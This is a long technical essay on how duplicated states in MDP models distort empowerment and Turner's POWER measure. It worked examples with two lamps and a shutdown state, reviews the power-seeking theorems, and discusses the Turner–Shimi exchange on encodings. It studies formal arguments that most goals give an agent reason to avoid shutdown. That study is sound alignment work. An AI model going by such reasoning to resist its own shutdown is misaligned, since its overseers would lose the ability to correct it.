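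The proof requires only that every blue button give the same odds for each label; the labels needn't be equally likely. The proof also covers the forced cycle, where the label depends on the time and not on the button, so empowerment is again 1 bit. If the agent could wait in the start state before moving, it could time its entry to be at any chosen duplicate when the horizon ended. It could also stay at the start, so with a horizon of at least k steps, splitting B would raise empowerment from log₂ 3 to log₂(k + 2).

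### Partial control of the label

Control can also be partial, with each blue button making one duplicate more likely but not certain. Suppose there are two duplicates, and each blue button leads to its own duplicate with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. Red still always leads to A.

Shannon gives a formula for channels whose inputs fall into groups that noise never mixes up. If group n has capacity Cₙ on its own, the whole channel has capacity

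C = log₂ Σ 2^(Cₙ).

In this case, the formula follows from the chain rule. If the agent presses a blue button with probability P, and the blue buttons alone have capacity C_B, the total information is H(P) + P × C_B, where H(P) is the entropy of the choice between red and blue. Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives P/(1 − P) = 2^(C_B), and substituting this back gives log₂(1 + 2^(C_B)). The 1 is 2^0, since red has capacity 0 on its own.

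The blue buttons form a symmetric channel with two outputs, so their capacity is

C_B = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.531 bits.

State-level empowerment is then log₂(1 + 2^0.531) ≈ log₂ 2.445 ≈ 1.29 bits. The agent reaches this value by pressing blue about 59% of the time. Other error rates give the following values.

| Chance of the wrong label | Capacity of the blue buttons | State-level empowerment |
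|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.29 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 1.10 bits |
| 45% | 0.01 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The agent chooses the label in the first row, and the label is random in the last. Slight influence over the label adds very little empowerment, whereas the reachable-state count is 3 in every row.

Repeated draws can give the agent control over a random label. Suppose the agent, once in B1 or B2, has a button that draws the label again at random. If it must fix its sequence of presses in advance, the two labels remain equally likely and empowerment stays at 1 bit. But if its policy can depend on the model's state, it can keep drawing until it gets its target label. With up to three draws, counting the one on entry, it ends with the wrong label 1/8 of the time. The blue policies then have a capacity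 of about 0.46 bits, and empowerment is log₂(1 + 2^0.46) ≈ 1.25 bits. As the number of draws allowed increases, empowerment approaches log₂ 3 bits.

The skills in *The Geometry of Empowerment* can react to the state in this way, but the policy then has to use a label that no observer can read. A policy that observes only the lamp has no information about when to stop, so it gains nothing from the extra draws.

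The starting state raises a similar problem. Suppose one button in B swaps the two labels and another leaves them unchanged. From B1, the agent can choose its final label, so its state-level empowerment is 1 bit. But an agent that is equally likely to be in B1 or B2, and does not know which, ends in each with probability 1/2 whatever it presses, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction with an agent on an infinite grid. That agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its coordinates, since four moves lead to four known squares, and none if it has no idea where it is.

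### Endpoints and trajectories

The classic definition of empowerment takes only the agent's final state as the output. Another version takes the whole trajectory, the sequence of states along the way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use this version and allow each action to depend on what has happened so far. They note that its value is never lower than that of the endpoint version, because the trajectory includes the endpoint. In a deterministic world, its value is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

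The two versions agree when the agent chooses a duplicate and then cannot leave it, because each trajectory just repeats its final state. They differ greatly if the agent can switch duplicates. Suppose each of k blue buttons leads to its own duplicate, from the start or from any other duplicate, while red does nothing once the agent is in B. After T steps, the agent can be in A or in any of the k duplicates, so the endpoint version gives log₂(k + 1) for every T. The trajectory version gives log₂(1 + k^T), because one trajectory goes through A and k^T go through B, where the agent picks a duplicate at each step. For large T, this is almost exactly T × log₂ k.

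| Steps | Unsplit, either version | Four duplicates, endpoint | Four duplicates, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 4.09 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits | 200 bits |

The agent still controls only one lamp, and only once. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find the same growth as the horizon lengthens on a board of switches that doesn't help with any of the user's goals. Duplicates don't affect the trajectory version if its output is the sequence of lamp colours, since there are only two such sequences.

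Duplicates can inflate the endpoint version more than the table suggests, because their number can grow with the horizon. Suppose a modeller adds to each state a hidden record of every button the agent has pressed. The record affects nothing else, so states that differ only in their records are duplicates. With one red and two blue buttons, there are 3^n possible records after n presses, and the endpoint version gives n × log₂ 3, or about 15.8 bits after ten presses. An agent already in A gets the same score, even though it can never change anything but the record.

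Salge and colleagues describe a similar problem with sensors in their 2013 introduction to empowerment. An agent that could sense all its past actions would have the same empowerment in every state, equal to the logarithm of the number of action sequences. They call this kind of problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because no state is better than any other for an agent that can sense and do everything.

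The "aggregated empowerment" of Salge and colleagues in the 2018 paper lies between the two versions. It counts the different sensor states the agent can reach at the horizon or pass through on the way, but not the orders in which it can visit them. Salge and colleagues use it to help a search program and describe it as somewhat different from empowerment. If it counted model states instead of sensor states, a forced cycle would raise it from log₂ 2 to log₂(k + 1) over k or more steps, although the agent cannot control the label.

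### Duplicate actions

A model can also contain several actions that do the same thing, like the spare blue button. Adding such duplicates doesn't change capacity, because only the total probability of pressing a blue button affects the outcome.

Duplicate actions do distort mutual information calculated with uniformly random actions, a shortcut that avoids searching for the best p(x). Jung and colleagues give an example with 100 actions, where 99 lead to one state and one leads to another. With uniform actions, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), as if the agent had almost no influence. The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the correct value for two distinct choices.

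The two-outcome world with 99 blue buttons has the same structure. With uniform actions, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits if all the blue buttons lead to one state. If each leads to its own duplicate, the mutual information is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, which is also the state-level capacity. Control over the lamp is the same in both models, with a capacity of 1 bit.

Longer horizons create duplicates even when no two single actions are alike, because many action sequences have the same result. Jung and colleagues show this in a three-state world with one dead end. From one of the other states, the agent has two distinct choices at every horizon they test, and capacity reflects this. But many of the 32 five-step sequences lead to the dead end, so when sequences are chosen uniformly at random, the effective number of choices falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five.

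Uniform inputs do no harm if the agent can decide what each input does. Ji and colleagues prove this for a fixed uniform distribution over skills. It holds because the policy can assign as many skills as necessary to any behaviour. In the two-outcome world, the policy would assign half the skills to red.

Random sampling can also miss an outcome that few actions produce. To save computing time in deterministic worlds, Salge and colleagues (2014) estimated empowerment by trying random action sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different sensor states they found. The chance of finding a particular state in m samples is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that one random sequence leads there. With 99 blue buttons and one red, 50 random presses miss the red lamp about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 bits instead of 1.

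## What do duplicates do to POWER when every state's reward is drawn independently?

Splitting B changes the start state's POWER under all three kinds of split. With two duplicates and IID rewards uniform between 0 and 1, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 if the agent chooses the duplicate and falls to 31/48 (about 0.646) if it is chosen at random. If the agent is forced to cycle between the two duplicates, POWER falls to between 31/48 and 2/3, depending on the discount rate.

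### Reading the formula from the inside out

Turner and colleagues prove that their definition of POWER is equivalent to

POWER(s, γ) = E over R of [ max over π of E over s′ of [ (1 − γ) × V_π(s′) ] ].

Here s′ is the state the agent enters next, and V_π(s′) is the value of policy π from there. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this discounted total into a weighted average, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step the agent can obtain from the next step onwards.

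The order of these operations determines how duplicates affect POWER. The maximum is inside the average over reward functions, so the agent knows every state's reward before it acts. But the maximum is outside the average over next states, so the agent has to act before its next state is drawn.

With agent-chosen or random duplicates, the agent stays forever in the state it enters, and the weighted average is just that state's reward. The formula then reduces to

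POWER(start) = E[ max over buttons of the expected reward of the state the button leads to ].

If every button has a certain result, this is the expected maximum of the available rewards.

### Agent-chosen duplicates

With k agent-chosen duplicates, the agent can pick the largest of k + 1 independent rewards, R(A) and R(B1) to R(Bk). All of them fall below x with probability x^(k+1), so the largest has mean

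∫₀¹ (1 − x^(k+1)) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 2) = (k + 1)/(k + 2).

POWER is 2/3 for the unsplit world, 3/4 with two duplicates and 4/5 with three. It approaches 1, the highest possible reward, as the number of duplicates grows. With 99 duplicates, it is 100/101, the same as for an agent that can choose among 100 differently coloured lamps.

Each extra duplicate adds less POWER than the one before, but duplicates can still reverse a ranking. A room with exits to four differently coloured lamps has a POWER of 4/5, while the start of a two-outcome world with four agent-chosen duplicates has a POWER of 5/6. State-level empowerment ranks these two the same way. The two measures agree on the ranking for any choice among terminal states with certain results. The number of states is 2^E, where E is the state-level empowerment, so POWER with uniform rewards is 2^E/(2^E + 1), which rises with E. For deterministic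 worlds in general, Turner conjectures only a lower bound on POWER, which uses the expected maximum of 2^E draws.

An extra independent draw raises the expected maximum for any continuous distribution, so POWER rises even when rewards aren't uniform. For example, if each reward falls below x with probability x², high rewards are more common than under the uniform distribution, and the expected maximum of n draws is 2n/(2n + 1). Splitting one of two states into two duplicates the agent can choose between then raises POWER from 4/5 to 6/7.

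### Random duplicates

With random duplicates, pressing any blue button gives one of the rewards R(B1), R(B2) and so on, each with equal probability. The agent knows these rewards but can't choose which one it gets. The expected reward from pressing blue is their average, which we call m, so the agent presses red if R(A) is larger than m.

1. Hold m fixed. R(A) exceeds m with probability 1 − m, and its mean in that case is (1 + m)/2. Otherwise the agent presses blue and expects m. The total is (1 − m)(1 + m)/2 + m × m = (1 + m²)/2.
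2. A uniform draw has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so the average of k independent draws has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(12k). The mean of m² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 1/4 + 1/(12k).
3. Substituting this into the first step gives POWER(start) = ½ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/(12k)) = 5/8 + 1/(24k).

For k = 1, this is 2/3, as before. It falls to 31/48 for two duplicates and approaches 5/8 as k grows.

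The agent can still light either lamp with certainty. POWER falls because splitting B changes the distribution of reward functions that POWER averages over. Before the split, 10% of reward functions gave B a reward above 0.9. With two random duplicates, only 2% give the blue buttons an expected reward above 0.9, because both draws must be high. Very low values also become rarer. An agent that can pick the better of two options benefits when their values are far apart, and averaging the duplicates' rewards brings those values closer together.

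This effect is easy to quantify because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Both options pay 1/2 on average, so

POWER(start) = 1/2 + ½ × E[ gap between the two options ].

The expected gap is 1/3 in the unsplit world and 7/24 with two random duplicates. With very many duplicates, blue's expected reward is almost exactly 1/2 under every reward function, and the expected gap is 1/4.

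The same thing happens for other reward distributions because the maximum is a convex function. If we hold R(A) fixed at a and plot max(a, m) against m, the line is flat up to a and then rises. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Now take k draws and leave out each one in turn. This gives k smaller averages, each of k − 1 draws, and the average of these is the average of all k draws. Convexity therefore implies that

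max(a, average of k draws) ≤ the average of max(a, each leave-one-out average).

Each leave-one-out average has the same distribution as the average in a world with k − 1 duplicates. Taking expectations on both sides shows that adding another random duplicate cannot raise POWER.

Random duplicates always lower POWER when the reward distribution is continuous. As the number of copies k grows, POWER approaches E[max(X, μ)], where X is one draw and μ is its mean. With the distribution that favours high rewards, it falls from 0.8 towards 62/81, or about 0.765. But if each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, random duplicates have no effect. The agent gets 1 if R(A) is 1. Otherwise it gets the average of the copies' rewards, which has mean 1/2, so POWER is 3/4 for every k. Turner and colleagues use continuous distributions for their IID results, so this exception doesn't arise there.

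### Splitting both outcomes

POWER falls further if the modeller splits A as well. If each lamp has k random duplicates, the agent chooses between two averages that both approach 1/2 as k grows. POWER therefore also approaches 1/2, its value at a dead end.

For k = 2, the gap between the two averages has the same distribution as ½|S − 2|, where S is the sum of four uniform draws. This holds because replacing each subtracted draw U with 1 − U doesn't change its distribution. The mean of |S − 2| is 7/15, so POWER is 1/2 + ½ × 7/30 = 37/60, or about 0.617. For k = 100, each average has variance 1/1200, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.041. This difference is approximately normal, so the mean gap is about 0.80 × 0.041 ≈ 0.033 and POWER is about 0.516.

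So an agent with full control over which lamp burns scores almost the same as one with no control. This could easily happen if a modeller describes each outcome in fine physical detail that the agent can't influence, such as where dust settles in the room.

Random duplicates can also distort comparisons of POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent that must follow a fixed chain of ℓ steps to reach a state with POWER p has POWER (1 − γ^ℓ) × E[X] + γ^ℓ × p at the start of the chain. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has to wait 20 steps before choosing between two unsplit lamps has a POWER of about 0.520, which is higher than that of an agent that can choose immediately between lamps with 100 random duplicates each.

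### The forced cycle

In a forced cycle of two, pressing blue gives the agent R(B1), then R(B2), then R(B1) again, and so on. The weighted average of these rewards is

(1 − γ) × [ R(B1) + γR(B2) + γ²R(B1) + … ] = ( R(B1) + γR(B2) ) / (1 + γ).

R(B1) has more weight because it comes first. The mean is still 1/2, and the variance is 1/12 times the sum of the squared weights, (1 + γ²)/(1 + γ)². The first two steps of the calculation for random duplicates apply to this average as well, so

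POWER(start) = 5/8 + (1 + γ²) / (24(1 + γ)²).

At γ = 0, only the first blue state matters and POWER is 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the two duplicates count equally and POWER approaches 31/48, the same as for two random duplicates. POWER now depends on the discount rate, which it didn't in the unsplit world.

In a cycle of k duplicates, the weights are proportional to 1, γ, γ² and so on. Adding up their squares as a geometric series gives

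POWER(start) = 5/8 + (1/24) × (1 − γ)(1 + γ^k) / ( (1 + γ)(1 − γ^k) ).

The table compares the three splits.

| Duplicates of B | Agent-chosen | Random | Forced cycle, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsplit) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.625 | 0.627 |

POWER does give the right answer for an agent already in the cycle. The agent has no choice there, so its average reward has mean 1/2, the same as in A or an unsplit B. The reachable-state count was k for the same position. Turner proves that POWER with IID rewards is never below the mean of a single draw, and that for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 it equals that mean only when all the agent's policies produce the same discounted state visits.

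### Partial control of the label

Duplicates have opposite effects on POWER depending on whether the agent or chance picks between them, so some intermediate degree of control must leave POWER unchanged. Suppose again that each of two blue buttons leads to the wrong duplicate with probability e. Let M be the larger of R(B1) and R(B2), and m the smaller. If e is at most 1/2, the better blue button has an expected reward of (1 − e)M + em.

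For two uniform draws, the mean of M² is 1/2, the mean of m² is 1/6, and the mean of M × m is 1/4, since M × m is just the product of the two draws. The mean square of the better button's value is therefore

(1 − e)²/2 + e²/6 + 2e(1 − e)/4 = 1/2 − e/2 + e²/6,

and adding 1 and halving gives

POWER(start) = 3/4 − e/4 + e²/12.

| Chance of the wrong label | POWER | State-level empowerment |
|---|---|---|
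| 0% | 0.750 | 1.58 bits |
| 1% | 0.748 | 1.53 bits |
| 10% | 0.726 | 1.29 bits |
| 25% | 0.693 | 1.10 bits |
| 45% | 0.654 | 1.00 bits |
| 50% | 0.646 | 1 bit |

POWER equals its unsplit value of 2/3 when e is about 38%. The benefit of choosing a label outweighs the loss from averaging only below that error rate. Empowerment has no such crossing point because it never falls below the original 1 bit.

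The same formula covers a forced cycle that the agent can enter at either duplicate. The agent enters at the one with the higher reward, so its average is (M + γm)/(1 + γ), which corresponds to e = γ/(1 + γ). Turner derives the same average for an agent that gets the better of two states first and then alternates. In the two-outcome world, POWER exceeds 2/3 if γ is less than about 0.62 and falls below 2/3 if γ is greater. The choice of entry point helps less as γ rises, because the agent then weights the two rewards more equally.

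Repeated draws work the other way, with patience raising the score. Suppose the agent enters one of two random duplicates and can then press a button to draw the label again. If it gets the better label it stays, and if it gets the worse one it collects m for a step and redraws. The value v of a draw satisfies

v = ½M + ½[ (1 − γ)m + γv ], so v = ( M + (1 − γ)m ) / (2 − γ).

This corresponds to e = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.9, e is about 9% and POWER is about 0.728. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 3/4, its value when the agent chooses which duplicate to enter. The agent gains from redrawing only if it knows which label it has drawn, as with empowerment.

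### An agent that doesn't know the wiring

Even when an agent could choose among duplicates, it may lack the knowledge to do so. Turner and colleagues raise a related problem. Some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, two of the five terminal states are almost impossible to discover by trial and error. With uniform rewards, an agent that has found only the other three scores 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, while one that knows about all five scores 5/6.

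In the two-outcome world, suppose each blue button leads to its own duplicate, but the agent doesn't know which button leads to which and can't find out by experiment, because the two states are duplicates. Either blue button is then worth the average of R(B1) and R(B2) to the agent, so this variant of POWER is 31/48. POWER is 3/4 if the agent knows which button leads to which, and it was 2/3 before the blue state was split.

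### Rewards that duplicates share

Splitting B affects POWER because each new state gets its own reward draw. Turner and colleagues chose IID rewards partly for their neutrality. They point out that someone could tailor a reward distribution to favour almost any action, and that the uniform IID distribution has maximum entropy, so it assumes as little as possible about the rewards. But which distribution has maximum entropy depends on the list of states. Listing the blue room as B1 and B2 instead of B gives it two draws instead of one, and B1 and B2 then have different rewards under almost every reward function, even though they are the same room.

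With class-level rewards, B1 and B2 always get the same draw, which we call b, and each calculation reduces to the original one:

- With agent-chosen duplicates, the agent picks the largest of R(A), b, b and so on, which is max(R(A), b).
- With random duplicates, the average of k copies of b is b.
- In a forced cycle, every weighted average of copies of b is also b.

POWER is therefore 2/3 in all three cases, for any k and any discount rate. Splitting a state doesn't change POWER in any other world either. All duplicates in a class have the same reward, and each action gives them the same probability of entering every other class. They therefore have the same optimal value with one step left and, by induction, with any number of steps left. Splitting a state then leaves its optimal value unchanged for each reward function, so the average is unchanged too.

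Class-level rewards are a special case of a construction in Turner's thesis, where an outcome has a list of features and its utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the two-outcome world has one feature for a red lamp and one for a blue lamp, with an independent random weight for each. B1 and B2 have the same features, so they get the same reward whatever the weights are.

There are also intermediate cases. Suppose two agent-chosen duplicates share a draw with probability q and get independent draws otherwise. Turner proves that the POWER of a mixture of reward distributions is the same mixture of their POWER values, so

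POWER(start) = (2/3)q + (3/4)(1 − q) = 3/4 − q/12.

Here q is also the correlation between R(B1) and R(B2). At q = 1/2, POWER is about 0.708. For random duplicates, it is (2/3)q + (31/48)(1 − q), which is about 0.656 at q = 1/2. Both values return to 2/3 only at q = 1, so even rare disagreement between the two rewards changes POWER.

But small disagreements have only a small effect. Turner proves that the difference in POWER between two reward distributions is at most their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in rewards, added up over all states, needed to turn one distribution into the other. If R(B2) is always within 0.01 of R(B1), POWER is therefore within 0.01 of 2/3. IID rewards inflate the score because they let two indistinguishable rooms differ in reward as much as a red room and a blue one.

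Whether duplicate states should be able to have different rewards depends on what counts as a goal. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner says that anyone who claims one state is really many also claims that reward functions can assign those states different rewards.

The effects of agent-chosen and random duplicates don't depend on every step having a reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises power in a similar way to Turner and colleagues, but uses finite decision trees with utilities only for final outcomes. If each outcome's utility were drawn independently, splitting one outcome into agent-chosen or random duplicates would give the same expected maxima as above. These trees have no loops, so they couldn't contain a forced cycle, and the modeller would have to decide whether to treat the whole cycle as one outcome.

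### A pair of states or one state listed twice?

An example from Turner and colleagues shows why the formula can't correct for duplicates by itself. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a lone terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, while each of two states that the agent can move freely between has a POWER of 2/3. The agent can go to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and stay there, so it gets the larger of two draws.

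This is sensible if the two states are different rooms, such as a red one and a green one. But suppose we list the lone terminal state twice, with a separate button leading to each copy. The agent can now move freely between two states, so its POWER is also 2/3. With k copies, it would be k/(k + 1).

The formula for POWER uses only the states, actions, transitions, discount rate and reward distribution. These are the same in both models, which differ only in their lamps. Turner's thesis proves more generally that, when rewards are IID, two states have equal POWER if renaming the states maps one state and its surroundings exactly onto the other. A red room and a green room therefore get the same POWER as two copies of a red room.

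Turner and colleagues say that any reasonable notion of power must rank having one choice above having none. That principle supports a higher score for the real pair, but it doesn't settle the case of the duplicated room, because the dispute there is over whether pressing one button instead of the other counts as a choice.

The upper bound on POWER is also the same whether or not the agent can choose among the duplicates. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the expected maximum reward over all states in the model, which is n/(n + 1) for n states with uniform IID rewards. The unsplit two-outcome world has three states, so its bound is 3/4. Splitting one outcome into k duplicates gives k + 2 states and a bound of (k + 2)/(k + 3).

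Dividing POWER by this bound, which rises as states are added, does not cancel the effect of duplicates. With two duplicates, the ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.94 if the agent chooses the label and falls to 0.81 if the label is assigned at random. In the second case, the bound rises from 3/4 to 4/5 while POWER falls.

Turner's thesis has a tighter bound, which counts only the states the agent could be in after exactly t steps. It takes the expected maximum reward among those states and computes a discounted average over t. With k duplicates, whether the agent chooses among them or lands on one at random, there are k + 1 such states at every step. The bound equals POWER when the agent chooses, but when the duplicate is random the bound rises to (k + 1)/(k + 2) while POWER falls. In a forced cycle, the agent could be in only two states at any step, A and whichever duplicate the cycle has reached,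 so the bound stays at 2/3 while POWER falls below it.

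## Can duplicates make shutdown look attractive, and who decides how many there are?

Turner and colleagues developed POWER as part of an argument that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They argue by counting reward functions, and splitting a state can reverse the result. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four terminal states. It has shut down in Off and is still running in X, Y and Z. With IID rewards, Off is best for 1/4 of reward functions. If a modeller splits Off into nine agent-chosen duplicates, shutting down is best for 3/4 of them.

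### How often an action is optimal

POWER describes how well placed an agent is, but not what it will do. For that, Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action:

P(s, a, γ) = the probability, over reward functions R, that some optimal policy for R takes action a in state s.

Turner (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can eat candy now or wait and then choose a chocolate bar or a hug. With IID rewards, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting. A very patient agent waits under 2/3 of reward functions, because two of the three terminal states can be reached only by waiting.

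Optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal, whereas POWER also depends on how much reward the agent gets from the optimal action, so splitting a state can affect them differently. In the two-outcome world with uniform rewards, random duplicates of B lower POWER, but pressing blue remains optimal with probability 1/2. This is because, if the duplicates' average reward is m, R(A) falls below m with probability m, and the mean of m is 1/2.

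### The power-seeking theorem

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores any reward it collects on the way to its final situation. Only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. An agent that stays in X spends all its time there, and one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each.

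The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D and D′, under two conditions:

- D contains an embedded copy of D′. This means that swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest alone, turns every outcome in D′ into an outcome in D.
- Any other outcome that is uniquely best for some reward function involves none of the states that appear in D or D′.

The conclusion is that for most reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal outcome. Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. A reward function's orbit contains every function that results from permuting its rewards among the states. In each orbit, at least as many functions favour D over D′ as favour D′ over D. The same holds for permutations of a probability distribution over reward functions, so the theorem doesn't require IID rewards.

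The four terminal states show why this works. Suppose a reward function makes Off the best state. Swapping the rewards of Off and X gives another function in the same orbit, under which X is best. Different starting functions give different results, so at least as many functions favour X as favour Off. The same swap works with Y and with Z. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that n such swaps guarantee a ratio of at least n to 1 if their results don't overlap. Here there are three, so at least three times as many functions favour staying on as favour shutting down. A direct count gives the same ratio, since four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and Off gets the highest reward in 6 of them while another state gets it in the other 18.

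Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown because models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can kill the player at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. They conclude that avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* states explicitly that the conclusion holds "if we represent hard shutdown as a single terminal state".

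### Splitting the shutdown state

If Off is split into k duplicates and the agent can choose which one to enter, it chooses among k + 3 terminal states. When rewards are drawn IID from any continuous distribution, each terminal state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal with probability k/(k + 3). This probability is 1/2 with three duplicates and 3/4 with nine.

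X, Y and Z can be swapped with three of the nine duplicates, so the duplicates contain an embedded copy of {X, Y, Z}. Turner and Tadepalli's result therefore gives the same three-to-one guarantee as before, but now in favour of shutdown.

Random duplicates have a different effect. The agent expects their average reward m if it shuts down, and this is optimal when X, Y and Z all have rewards below m. With uniform rewards, that happens with probability m³, whose mean we can calculate in three steps:

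1. Write m = 1/2 + e, where e has mean 0 and variance 1/(12k).
2. Expanding the cube gives m³ = 1/8 + (3/4)e + (3/2)e² + e³. The terms in e and e³ average to 0 because e is symmetric around 0.
3. The mean is therefore 1/8 + (3/2) × 1/(12k) = 1/8 + 1/(8k).

In a forced cycle, an agent that maximises average reward gives each duplicate equal weight, so the result is the same.

| Duplicates of Off | Agent-chosen | Random or forced cycle |
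|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsplit) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 3/4 | 5/36 |
| Limit | 1 | 1/8 |

Shutdown becomes less likely to be optimal because an average of many draws rarely beats the best of three single draws. With ten running states instead of three, the probability would fall from 1/11 towards (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, as more draws are averaged.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover random duplicates

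If shutting down leads at random to one of two duplicates, Off1 or Off2, its long-run outcome is half Off1 and half Off2. Swapping states can move these halves to other states but can't combine them. Since X, Y and Z are all single states, this outcome has no embedded copy among them, and none of them has an embedded copy in it. Turner and colleagues note that irregular chance events can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

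The conclusion still holds for two or three random duplicates. If the duplicates' average reward is higher than the rewards of X, Y and Z, we can swap each duplicate's reward with that of a different running state. The best running state then has a reward at least as high as the duplicates' old average, and their new average is below the old one. So every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on.

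With four random duplicates, there are too few running states to swap each duplicate with a different one, and which option is better in more arrangements depends on the reward function. Suppose the reward is 1 at one of the seven terminal states and 0 at the rest. In four of the seven arrangements, the 1 falls on a duplicate, so shutting down is worth 1/4 and staying on is worth nothing. Staying on is better in the other three. If the reward is instead 0 at one state and 1 at the rest, staying on is better in the four arrangements where the 0 falls on a duplicate, and the other three are ties. So no claim that "most" reward functions favor one option, in the theorem's sense, can be true of both orbits.

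A different formalism gives the same boundary. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* calls agents "hard to please" if nearly every outcome is bad for them and "easy to please" if nearly every outcome is good. It proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of both kinds. One of its partial rankings puts option A at least as high as option B if, after some relabelling of outcomes, A makes available every lottery that B does. An agent that can reach X, Y or Z can also randomise among them, which gives it any lottery with two or three equal chances. The running states therefore rank above two or three random duplicates. But a lottery with four equal chances needs four outcomes, so with four duplicates neither option ranks above the other.

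### "A million different states"

The number of duplicates affects the result so much that it matters who decides it. Turner discussed this in an online exchange about the theorems, using a small diagram in which going down leads to one terminal state and going right leads, through further choices, to three. As he put the objection, the single state might really be "a million different states" that only seem similar to us. If the agent could choose among them, going down would be optimal for 99.9997% of reward functions. Turner had once accepted that the theorems therefore depend on subjective modelling choices, but he came to think this was wrong.

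Turner's reply starts from how people build agents. A trained policy takes in an observation and outputs an action, so its designers must decide how to encode both. They might encode states as Pac-Man screens or camera images, and actions as numbers sent to motors. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the encodings and the dynamics of the world fully determine the MDP. Turner therefore thinks it is factually wrong about the encoding to say that Pac-Man's game-over state is really "5 googolplex" states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros).

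This answers the duplicated-state test well where it applies. If the state is the observation, two states with the same observation are one state, so duplicates can't exist. Turner's point that splitting a state also lets its duplicates have different rewards is useful too. A trainer has to compute an agent's reward from some record of what happened, so if no record can distinguish Off1 from Off2, no trainer can reward them differently. The exception is a simulator that stores the label in memory, where the reward code could read it even though the agent can't.

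The answer is weaker when the agent sees only part of the world. Turner thought it would carry over to such cases, but there the encoding fixes only the observations, not how many hidden states correspond to seeing a blue lamp.

Even with full observation, an encoding can distinguish between states in ways that have little to do with control. In the Pac-Man model of Turner and colleagues, the game-over screen shows the final configuration of the game, so there are many game-over states. Turner's *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* supposes a generic game-over screen, so there is only one. The player is dead in either case, and the difference in count comes from the encoding.

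### Who chooses the encoding?

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, accepted that the encodings and the dynamics fix the model but replied that the choice of encoding is open. One could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then no longer be power-seeking, because each direction would lead to one terminal state and, with IID rewards, would be optimal half the time.

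Shimi saw a trade-off in choosing how many states a model should have, because fewer states keep it simple but more let the agent respond to the subtle differences that matter for good play. He expected reasonable compromises to give mostly similar models. He also worried that one might have to run optimal agents to find out which model was right, which would defeat the purpose if they were dangerous. Turner answered that knowing the dynamics and the encodings is enough.

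To predict what future agents will do, Turner proposed combining the dynamics of the world with one's beliefs about which architecture people will build and which rewards they will give it. He did not claim that one architecture is correct for all purposes. Suppose we give a 90% probability to an agent having a single Off state and 10% to it having nine agent-chosen duplicates. With IID rewards, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.30. This number is not arbitrary if the beliefs are well founded. Turner also thought it plausible, but did not assert, that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice. The difference between 1/4 and 3/4 shows that the choice can matter a lot when rewards are IID.

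Shimi's three-state model merges screens that look different, so it is not simply the reverse of splitting Off. The duplicated-state test would count those screens as duplicates only if the agent could sense nothing except whether it is alive. Shimi is therefore right that the answer depends partly on a design decision, namely what the agent can sense.

### The unread blog and the action log

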